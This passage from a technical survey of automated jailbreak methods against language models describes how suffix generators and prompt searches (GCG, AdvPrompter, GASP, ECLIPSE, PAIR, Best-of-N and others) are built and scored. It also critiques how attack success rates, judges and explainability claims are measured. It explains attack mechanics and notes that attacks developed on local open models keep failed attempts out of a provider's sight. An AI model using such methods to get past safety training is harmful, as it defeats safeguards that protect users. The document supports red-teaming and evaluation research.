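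*SALSA* (2026) presents a recent generator of this kind and compares it with *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a successor to AmpleGCG. Both attacks got Mistral-7B, an older open model, to answer every request, so their success rates were the same. Four researchers therefore rated each attack's answers to 20 requests on a five-point scale. SALSA's answers averaged 4.6 for relevance and AmpleGCG-Plus's averaged 3.6, although an automatic judge had counted them all as successes. Since 2026, researchers have also used AI agents to design new suffix optimizers (*Claudini*, 2026).

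### AdvPrompter: readable suffixes without gradients

AmpleGCG learned from gibberish and writes gibberish, which a filter for unnatural text can easily catch. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a generator to write suffixes that read like a natural continuation of the request. Their loss has two parts:

L = −Σₜ (1/t) log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ · R(s)

The first part is GCG's loss with a weight of 1/t on each token, so the second token counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much, and so on. In the five-token example, it is 2.32 for suffix A and 1.17 for suffix B, which ranks them correctly. R(s) is the negative log probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the suffix as a continuation of the request. It is high for gibberish, and λ sets its weight in the total.

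AmpleGCG's designers collected all their examples first and then trained the generator. AdvPrompter alternates between the two:

1. For each training request, a search builds a suffix one token at a time. The generator proposes several possible next tokens, and the search scores them with the loss. It keeps several partial suffixes at once, because the best first token doesn't always lead to the best suffix.
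2. The generator trains on the suffixes that the search found, then proposes tokens for the next round.

As the generator improves, the search has better tokens to choose from and finds suffixes that make better training examples. Training took about 16 hours on two GPUs for the smaller targets. The trained generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds.

The search never computes a gradient through the target. Paulus and colleagues concluded that gradients aren't essential for finding readable suffixes, because few tokens make sense at any point and a language model can propose them. Training is still gray-box, because the search needs the target's log probabilities for a particular opening of the reply, including tokens the target might never write itself. An API that reports log probabilities only for the target's actual reply would not be enough.

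Results varied greatly by target. The table shows the success rates on test requests that were not used in training.

| Target | One suffix | Ten suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, with a head start | 12.5% | 46.1% |

To give the generator a head start, Paulus and colleagues first trained it on suffixes that the same search had found for Vicuna. Without this training, it made little progress on Llama 2, because a generator that learns from its own successes has few good examples to learn from when it almost never succeeds.

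### Methods that learn from the target's replies

GCG, AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter all depend on the probability that the target model's reply opens affirmatively. Two other methods score the whole reply instead, so they need only the target's text output.

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) also trained a generator. The generator first learned to imitate suffixes that a language model without safety training had written for AdvBench requests, and then adapted to a particular target. For each training request, it wrote a pool of candidate suffixes. Trying all of them on the target would have taken many queries, so GASP used Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which experiments to run when only a few are practical.

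GASP uses the generator's activations to represent each suffix as a list of numbers, so that similar suffixes have similar numbers. A statistical model then uses the results for nearby suffixes to predict how well each untested suffix will do and how uncertain that prediction is. GASP next tries a suffix that either looks promising or is very uncertain. LLM-Fuzzer's bandit score also favors promising or uncertain templates, but it doesn't learn from the results of similar templates.

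A second language model scores each reply on 21 questions about harmful content. Finally, the generator trains on the ranking, which makes the best suffix for a request more probable and the others less probable.

Basani and Zhang called this scoring system GASPEval. They used it to guide the training and as one of three judges in the tests. Another judge, the scoring system StrongREJECT, was not used in the main training. The table gives success rates with ten suffixes per request.

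| Target | AdvPrompter, StrongREJECT | AdvPrompter, GASPEval | GASP, StrongREJECT | GASP, GASPEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 7% | 31% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 5% | 34% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 17% | 31% | 68% |

The two judges gave AdvPrompter similar success rates, but GASPEval gave GASP about twice the rate that StrongREJECT did, most likely because GASP learned to produce what GASPEval rewards, some of which StrongREJECT doesn't count as harmful. Basani and Zhang instead attribute the gap to StrongREJECT being stricter and missing subtle jailbreaks, but a stricter judge should have lowered AdvPrompter's figures too. GASP still did better than AdvPrompter under StrongREJECT, so its advantage on these models doesn't depend entirely on GASPEval.

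*An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECLIPSE, a program that generates suffixes without a specially trained model. It prompts an ordinary language model to write short suffixes for a request, then tries them on the target, and a classifier scores each reply from 0 to 1. The program then prompts the model for better suffixes, giving it some earlier ones with their scores. Half of these examples are the highest scorers so far, and the rest are chosen at random to keep the search from narrowing too early.

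ECLIPSE uses GPTFuzzer's classifier, but it uses the score as well as the verdict. An unsuccessful suffix can therefore still guide the next attempt if it gets a slightly more harmful reply.

ECLIPSE succeeded on 75% of 100 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 and on 97% to 99% of those to Vicuna, Falcon (another open model) and GPT-3.5. Jiang and colleagues then removed the record of earlier scores, so that the model generated each new suffix without feedback. The success rate dropped to 35% on Llama 2 but stayed at 94% or higher on the other three. Feedback made a large difference only on Llama 2, the hardest target to break.

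By default, the target model generates the suffixes used against it. When Jiang and colleagues tried different pairings of the three open models, Llama 2 generated the most effective suffixes for every target, although it was also the hardest to jailbreak.

### How much better than GCG?

The papers on all four later methods report large gains over GCG, but the size of each gain depends on how well GCG did in the same study. The table collects GCG's results on the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

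| Study | Separate suffix for each request | One shared suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 56% | 84% |
| Liao and Sun, 30 random requests | 20% | 23% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 24% | 1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 12% | not tested |
| Basani and Zhang, AdvBench requests | 46% | not tested |

All five rows use requests from AdvBench, yet the result for a shared suffix ranges from 1% to 84%. The studies sampled different requests, used different judges, and probably differed in some details of how they ran the model. Results also varied on Falcon, where GCG with separate suffixes succeeded on 21% of requests in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 100% in Paulus and colleagues'.

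This weakens some of the headline comparisons. Jiang and colleagues report that ECLIPSE was 2.4 times as successful as GCG on average, but the low result on Falcon accounts for part of that difference. Llama 2 is a better test, because ECLIPSE's 75% is higher than any figure for separate suffixes in the table.

### Access in training and access in use

The table sets out the access that each method needs.

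| Method | Access needed to develop it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients from a source model | Text only |
| AmpleGCG | Gradients from a source model | Text only |
| AdvPrompter | Log probabilities from a source model | Text only |
| GASP | Text replies from the target | Text only |
| ECLIPSE | None, as nothing is trained on the target | Text only, with replies guiding the search |

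AmpleGCG's 99% on Llama 2 is a white-box result, although all five methods are black-box by the last column alone. The finished generator doesn't use the target's internals, but it was trained on suffixes that GCG had found with Llama 2's own gradients. To attack a closed model, an attacker would have to rely on transfer from open ones, which Liao and Sun also tested, with very uneven results.

The same applies to AdvPrompter, which is why Basani and Zhang's comparison of methods lists it as not black-box. Its training could in principle run on a closed model, but only through an API that exposes more than usual. GASP and ECLIPSE are black-box at both stages, provided the attacker has another model to score the replies.

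Being black-box throughout also exposes the attacker's failed attempts. GCG, AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter make theirs on a copy of an open model, where nobody else can see them. GASP and ECLIPSE learn from the target, so their failed attempts go to the company that runs it, and the company can look for them.

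## What an attack success rate measures

AmpleGCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 99% counted by request, where a request counts as a success if at least one of its 200 suffixes works. Counted by suffix, the rate was only about 5.5%, because about 11 of the 200 suffixes worked for a typical request.

### Several quantities with one name

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sort out the definitions that researchers use. Results from earlier in the report illustrate four of them, all on Llama 2:

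| Quantity | What counts as a success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | One response to one prompt | 5.5% for AmpleGCG's suffixes |
| Per request | At least one of k responses to the request | 99% for AmpleGCG, k = 200 |
| Best single template | A request that the best template breaks | 58% for LLM-Fuzzer |
| Set of templates | A request that any template in the set breaks | 85% for LLM-Fuzzer's best five |

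All but the first tend to rise when the attacker has more candidates to choose from, even if the candidates are no better.

The same label can mean different things in different papers. Yu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the success rate of their best template. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 17 attacks, uses it for a success rate that allows a different prompt for each request.

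### The requests in the test

Many suffix studies draw on AdvBench, a set of 520 requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them are essentially the same. An attack that works on one of these 24 probably works on the others, so results on AdvBench provide less evidence than its size suggests.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed *HarmBench* to make results comparable, and first used it to test 18 attack methods on 33 models. Its requests cover various subjects, and some are plain while others come with a realistic context (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). HarmBench also supplies a classifier to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, another 2024 benchmark, has 100 harmful requests. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage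 points at 95% confidence. With 200, the margin is about 7 points.

An attack success rate is also a poor measure of safety if the model has no reason to refuse the requests. Chu and colleagues wrote or collected 160 questions, and Llama 3 answered 39% of them with no attack at all. GPTFuzzer's success rate on the same model was 31%, so asking the questions directly worked better than the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one question, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. This was partly because many of the questions ask whether the model can do something rather than asking it to do it.

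### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent p = 2% chance of success and the attack makes k = 200 attempts per request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. An attack can therefore have a high success rate per request even when most of its attempts fail.

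Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that didn't account for the number of attempts per request. The researchers who ran it reported that their own attack, which only changes a model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, while GCG succeeded on 31%. But their attack drew 392 responses to each request and GCG drew one. With 392 responses, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

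The formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half never work. The average is still 2%, but 200 attempts break only half the requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that chances vary in much this way in repeated attacks on several commercial and open models with 159 HarmBench requests. The formula fitted each request separately, but for most models many requests had a tiny chance of success, so the overall rate rose more slowly than the formula would predict from the average.

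Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

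where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. For example, α = 0.4 and β = 19.6 give an average chance of 2% per attempt. After 200 attempts the success rate is only about 60%, and reaching 98% would take more than 300,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of under 2 percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method.

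Attempts on the same request can also depend on one another. Variants of one template or suffix are often so similar that if one fails, the next is likely to fail too. Feedback can instead make later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Neither the basic formula nor the beta model accounts for this dependence, so both apply only to attacks whose attempts on a request are independent.

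In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, sampling randomness affected the two kinds of rate differently. They sent 100 unmodified requests to Llama 2 under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance slightly above zero on others, and 49 attempts were enough to turn some of those small chances into successes.

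### Success within a budget of calls

A fair comparison gives every attack the same number of attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, do this by counting target calls, meaning responses that the attacker obtains from the target. Let sᵢ(B) be 1 if the judge accepts any of the first B responses for request i, and 0 otherwise. For n requests,

ASR@B = (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ(B)

Suppose an attack is tried on three requests. Its first success comes at call 1 for one request and at call 4 for another, and it never succeeds on the third. Its success rate is 1/3 at B = 1 and 2/3 at B = 5.

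He and colleagues also report the average number of calls, which depends on the budget B because a failed request counts as B calls. In the example, the attack breaks two requests, after 1 and 4 calls, and fails on the third. The average is (1 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3.3 calls when B is 5 and (1 + 4 + 100)/3 = 35 calls when B is 100.

Every response counts as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and any responses the attack uses to warm up. Other studies count differently. Chu and colleagues note that a "step" is a round of optimization in GCG but a query to the target in TAP, a method similar to PAIR that explores several lines of revision at once. They allowed most methods 50 changes to the prompt per request and GCG 500 rounds. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama 2 and GPTFuzzer on 41%, but those budgets are not equivalent, and GCG also had access to the model's gradients.

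### Eleven attacks with the same budget

He and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 100 calls to the target model per request. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight family) and GPT-4o. Attacks that needed a language model to write or revise prompts used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged all the responses.

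Seven of the attacks rely on such a helper model. Three others are fixed sets of five or eight handwritten transformations. The last, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the request and tries again.

| Attack | Type | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Helper model | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack | Fixed set | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CipherChat | Fixed set | 84.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% |
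| Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | Helper model | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Helper model | 96.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Helper model | 92.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| PAIR | Helper model | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | Helper model | 78.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% |
| AutoDAN | Helper model | 29.5% | 29.5% | 27.7% |
| DeepInception | Fixed set | 56.5% | 34.0% | 24.1% |

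On average, Best-of-N beat six of the seven attacks that use a helper model, and two of the fixed sets did even better with at most eight calls, so elaborate search did not guarantee success. But results varied widely between targets, and much of Best-of-N's lead came from the gpt-oss models. On the larger one it reached 71%, while the best helper-model attack other than ReNeLLM reached 30.5%. On GPT-4o, five of the seven helper-model attacks did better than Best-of-N.

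GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 78.5% on Llama 3.1 8B to 15% on GPT-4o, but both figures depend on the test setup. On JailbreakBench, with the same helper model and judge, its rate on GPT-4o was 38%. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen with Mistral-7B as the helper, the rate was 19.5% on HarmBench and 10% on JailbreakBench. The budget of 100 calls was also small for GPTFuzzer, which had up to 500 per question in Yu and colleagues' tests.

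Chu and colleagues also tested GPTFuzzer on Llama 3.1 8B and got a success rate of 25%, less than a third of the rate in He and colleagues' study. The two teams used different requests, helper models, budgets and judges, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The budget also changes which attack looks best. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after 5 calls (60.5% versus 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96%). JailbreakBench showed similar reversals. The table gives average success rates across the five targets.

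| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

PAIR starts with a lower success rate than GPTFuzzer but overtakes it within five calls. Feng and colleagues saw another reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that trailed after one attempt led after 15.

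Counting only calls to the target leaves out the calls an attack can make to a helper model. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request but an average of about 17 helper calls. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and an average of about 7 helper calls. An attacker worried about detection would prefer ReNeLLM, while one paying for the helper might prefer PAIR.

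He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times on two of the targets, and the broad pattern held. Resampling accounts for the choice of requests, but not for chance variation between runs or errors by the judge. Some of the call counts in the Mistral runs also look wrong. GPTFuzzer broke 3% of JailbreakBench requests on the larger gpt-oss model in a reported average of 61 calls, but if each failure counts as 100 calls, the average can't be below 97. Some searches may have stopped before using their full budget.

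None of the 11 attacks is a suffix generator, so the study provides no evidence on whether GASP or ECLIPSE would beat GPTFuzzer with the same number of calls.

### How judges change the result

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without them as a jailbreak, including responses that contain nothing useful. Souly and colleagues call these empty jailbreaks. They tried to reproduce a paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and found that the full responses were generally vague or incoherent.

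Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the response is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, which StrongREJECT converts to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal (refused = 1) scores 0. A response that doesn't refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375, but keyword matching would count it as a full success.

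Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with human scores on 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks and four models. The human score for each response was the median of five people's scores. The table shows each judge's average error on the scale from 0 to 1, and how well its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking (1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal).

| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
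|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching made jailbreaks look far more successful than they were and tended to rank them in the wrong order. The two best judges, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, have almost no average error, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that average. On responses that people rated as at least partly harmful, StrongREJECT was off by an average of 0.20 and the HarmBench classifier by 0.24.

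Empty jailbreaks are common partly because an attack can make the model's answers worse. To separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

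A classifier trained on human labels also makes mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 HarmBench responses that people had labeled. Precision is the share of responses flagged by the judge that people also labeled harmful, and recall is the share of responses labeled harmful by people that the judge also flagged. The last column is the success rate each judge would report for these responses, calculated from Gao's figures. The success rate based on the human labels is 45%.

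| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges without tuning the wording, so larger models or better prompts might do much better. Still, a judge can miss most successful attacks just as easily as it can count failed ones as successes.

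Using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison fair either. If the true success rate is α, and the judge wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, it will on average report

reported rate = recall × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules, but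 on 64% and 36% when judged by a language model.

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision roughly removes the false successes, but it doesn't add back the jailbreaks the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often the attack works. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier counts about 16% of failed attempts as successes. If that held for an attack with a true success rate of 5%, the classifier's precision would fall from 84% to about 24%.

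False successes build up over repeated attempts, so they can change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to five kinds of attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correcting for precision and the lowest afterward. Best-of-N's good results in He and colleagues' study may therefore be partly false successes, though Schwinn and colleagues tested an older version of Llama Guard, along with three other judges.

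Schwinn and colleagues also found that the judges were only slightly better than chance at separating harmful responses from harmless ones. Gao reported 90% accuracy for the HarmBench classifier, which both studies tested. The two results are compatible because people in Schwinn's study labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance figure therefore describes difficult cases, which matter most when a search keeps trying until the judge accepts a response.

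### What a comparison needs

Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' study without any attack and drew 50 responses to each, using a very random sampling setting. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Tests of any attack that makes many attempts therefore need a control that sends the plain request the same number of times.

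Before readers can compare two methods, a report on each should also give:

- the exact model version, its settings and the maximum length of its responses
- the requests, whether the search had already used them, and how many the model answers without an attack
- what counts as a success, when the search stops, and the success rate at several budgets of target calls
- the helper model, the number of calls to it, and the cost of any earlier training
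- the judge's precision and recall on human-labeled responses from each attack and each target

Schwinn and colleagues add that a search should collect several responses that the judge accepts for each request, because a single acceptance may be an error.

LLM-Fuzzer's 58% and AmpleGCG's 99% on Llama 2 do not meet most of these conditions. LLM-Fuzzer's figure is the success rate of a single template, while AmpleGCG's allows 200 suffixes per request. The two studies also used different requests and judges. A fair test would give both programs the same new requests and the same number of calls to the target model, and have people check a sample of the successes from each.

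## What it means to say that these methods lack explainability

Even a carefully measured success rate shows only how often an attack works. Critics often add that automated jailbreaks lack explainability, but this complaint can refer to any of three things:

- **The text:** can a person read the template or suffix and make sense of it?
- **The search:** can anyone say why the program kept this candidate and dropped another?
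- **The model's failure:** what in the target model let the harmful request through?

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Method | Is the text readable? | Is it clear why the program kept a candidate? | Does the method identify the fault in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | Yes, the judge accepted a response | No |
| PAIR | Yes | Partly, since a language model decides what to try next | No |
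| GCG | No | Yes, it had the lowest loss | No |
| AmpleGCG | No | Partly, since a neural network writes the suffixes | No |

GCG has the clearest search of the four methods because anyone with the source model can recompute the losses and confirm each choice, even though the final string is unintelligible to a reader. None of the four methods identifies the fault in the model, which is what a developer most needs to know.

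### Opposite uses of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" for different items on this list, sometimes reaching opposite conclusions. In *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) called their program's prompts interpretable because people can read them, unlike the gibberish of earlier gradient-based attacks. Their program is different from the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) also uses the word in its subtitle, to describe black-box jailbreaks.

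In *Babel*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit gradient-based suffix methods with "high interpretability" and write that black-box searches over templates and prompts often lack it, because they ignore the safety mechanisms inside the model. By this usage GCG is highly interpretable, although another paper calls its suffixes uninterpretable. That paper's judgment is about the text of the suffix, while the one in *Babel* is about the method's connection to the model's internals.

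The second judgment overstates how explainable GCG is. Gradients help it choose tokens, but they don't explain why the finished suffix works despite safety training.

### The argument from verdicts

The argument that black-box search can't explain a model's failure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The search receives only a verdict on each output.
2. A verdict shows whether an attempt worked, but not why.
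3. The surviving text contains no record of the cause.
4. Therefore, the method alone can't show what to repair in the model or where else the attack will work.

GPTFuzzer receives only verdicts as feedback when it works on one request at a time, and those verdicts may contain less information than the argument assumes. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, gives the judge only the response and the original request. It leaves out the jailbreak prompt because the rewriting may have obscured the request. The judge therefore can't attribute a success to any part of the prompt.

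Other programs get more feedback. ECLIPSE receives a score, PAIR the text of each refusal, and AutoDAN the probability of a chosen opening. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how much extra feedback helps an attacker. They call the observable output of one query Z and the success or failure of the attack T. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the number of bits by which Z reduces uncertainty about T. By their formula, the number of queries needed to keep the chance of failure down to ε is about

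N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is 6.6, so an attacker would need about 660 queries if each revealed 0.01 bits and about 66 if each revealed 0.1 bits. The formula applies only to weak signals, because a single reply that settled the question would be enough for any ε.

In tests on seven models, attacks needed about a thousand queries when they could see only the text of the answer, about a hundred when they could also see logits, and a few dozen when they could also read the model's reasoning. These round figures cover jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. The jailbreak tests used OpenAI's moderation service as the judge, which did poorly at ranking attacks in Souly and colleagues' comparison, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

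The first premise is therefore false for many programs, but richer feedback does little to explain why the model fails. Kaneko and Baldwin measured information about whether an attack succeeds, and an attacker can have plenty of that information without learning why the attack works.

### Why the same verdict can have different causes

Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses. On Mistral-7B, for example, they found that GPTFuzzer succeeded on 85% of requests and PAIR on 79.5%. Judging from their figures, adding the safety classifier Llama Guard cut GPTFuzzer's rate to about 1.5% but PAIR's only to 60%. PAIR may have adapted to the filter's refusals, which could account for some of the difference. Either way, one could not have predicted this difference from the original success rates.

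In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) looked inside five open models for differences between jailbreak attempts that succeeded and those that failed. They collected 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether the attempt would succeed. On test attempts from methods that were also in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% on three of the models.

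The researchers then left one attack method at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. If every successful jailbreak changed the activations in the same way, a probe trained on nine methods should have been accurate on the tenth.

The drop could also have occurred because the probes learned only to recognize which method wrote a prompt, and nothing about causes. That could be enough to score well on familiar methods, since some succeed far more often than others. But Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations during a run, and this made the models more or less likely to comply, so the probes had captured something that affects behavior. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may have missed a shared cause and that the exact nature of the features remains unclear.

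A tester can't tell these causes apart using a single verdict, but can sometimes do so by comparing many verdicts. Suppose a template succeeds in 40% of attempts, in 38% when its fictional role is removed, and in 5% when its required format is removed. If there are enough attempts to rule out chance, the tester can conclude from the verdicts alone that the format matters much more than the role.

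GPTFuzzer doesn't collect its verdicts this way. Its operators change many things at once, and it discards the failed variants, which a tester would need for comparison. Black-box access doesn't rule out learning about causes, so the second premise describes a weakness in the search's design.

### What the surviving text preserves

The judge accepts or rejects the response to a whole prompt, so the search keeps sentences that contribute nothing to the jailbreak. A successful template may contain a role, a backstory and a set of rules when only one of them has any effect, and the final text doesn't show which one.

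GPTFuzzer keeps a partial record in the form of a tree that links each template to its parent. But every template in the tree is either an original seed or has succeeded at least once, so comparing a parent with its child rarely shows which part of a template made it work. A log that also included the failed templates would be more useful.

Converting a gibberish suffix into readable text doesn't explain why the suffix worked. *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts* (Das, Raff and colleagues, 2024) converted such suffixes into ordinary sentences and put them into longer prompts, some of which worked. Because the prompts also contained a fictional context, their success doesn't even show that the converted sentences contributed.

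Developers who don't know why a jailbreak template works will struggle to diagnose the weakness it exploits. They can still train a model to refuse the templates that a search finds, and testers can try those templates on another model. But the developers won't know whether the training removed the weakness or only taught the model to recognize those templates. GPTFuzzer often succeeded where all its seed templates had failed, so a model's resistance to known templates is weak evidence that the weakness is gone.

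### Ablations, readable templates and named strategies

Ablations explain why one version of these programs performs better than another, but they don't explain what a longer introduction or a fluent rewrite does to the target model. For example, removing GPTFuzzer's Expand operator hurt its performance more than removing Rephrase, and Liu and colleagues found that rewriting by a language model improved AutoDAN more than replacing words with synonyms.

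A template can be readable without showing why it works. If a successful template assigns the model a role, the role may have caused the failure, but the template's length, its format or a phrase near the end could also be responsible. A reader will naturally credit the role, but that explanation is a hypothesis, and testing it means changing the role while keeping the rest of the template the same.

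Researchers also name attacks after the attacker's strategy, such as role-play or persuasion. ReNeLLM, for instance, hides a request inside an apparently harmless task. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, it succeeded on 91% of requests to Mistral-7B and on none to Qwen2.5-Max. The strategy was the same, so its name can't explain why the attack worked on only one of the models.

### A causal analysis of prompt features

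In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (February 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues tried to go beyond such labels. They combined 100 templates with 50 harmful queries and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They described each prompt by 37 features that a person can recognize, using simple rules for features such as length and GPT-4o for features such as tone. A language model gave each response one or more of five labels: harmful, warning, refusing, guiding or neutral.

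A learning program then built a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The researchers ruled out many arrows in advance, leaving 628 of 1,764 possible ones, and the program kept 213. Five features appeared most often as direct causes of harmful answers:

- the type of disguise applied to the text
- a character with admirable traits
- a background task
- the number of steps in the task
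- the amount of background information

The same five features top the list for responses with warnings, and four of them are also among the top five for refusals. A background task is on the list for all five kinds of response. The lists can overlap because a feature could make harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. But the lists don't give the direction of each effect, so they can't show which features specifically weaken a model's safeguards.

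The amount of data is also smaller than it looks, because most of the features belong to the template and there were only 100 templates. Sending the same template with 50 queries to seven models gives a better estimate of how well that template works, but it doesn't help separate the effects of features that always occur together in it.

Pan and colleagues support their causal claims with three tests. In the first, they shuffled the data so that features no longer matched responses. The program then found only 78 arrows, and its F1 score for classifying prompts, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.66. This shows that the original graph reflected real patterns in the data. But shuffling destroys all correlations, so the test can't distinguish causes from other associations.

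The second test is stronger because it changes the prompts, using a language model to strengthen features that the graph marked as causes. On the researchers' own data, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 28.0% on Qwen, but only from 14.3% to 15.1% on Llama 3. Some relative gains on public benchmarks were much larger because the starting rates were very low. For example, the reported 115% improvement for Llama 3 on StrongREJECT requests was a rise from 1.7% to 3.6%.

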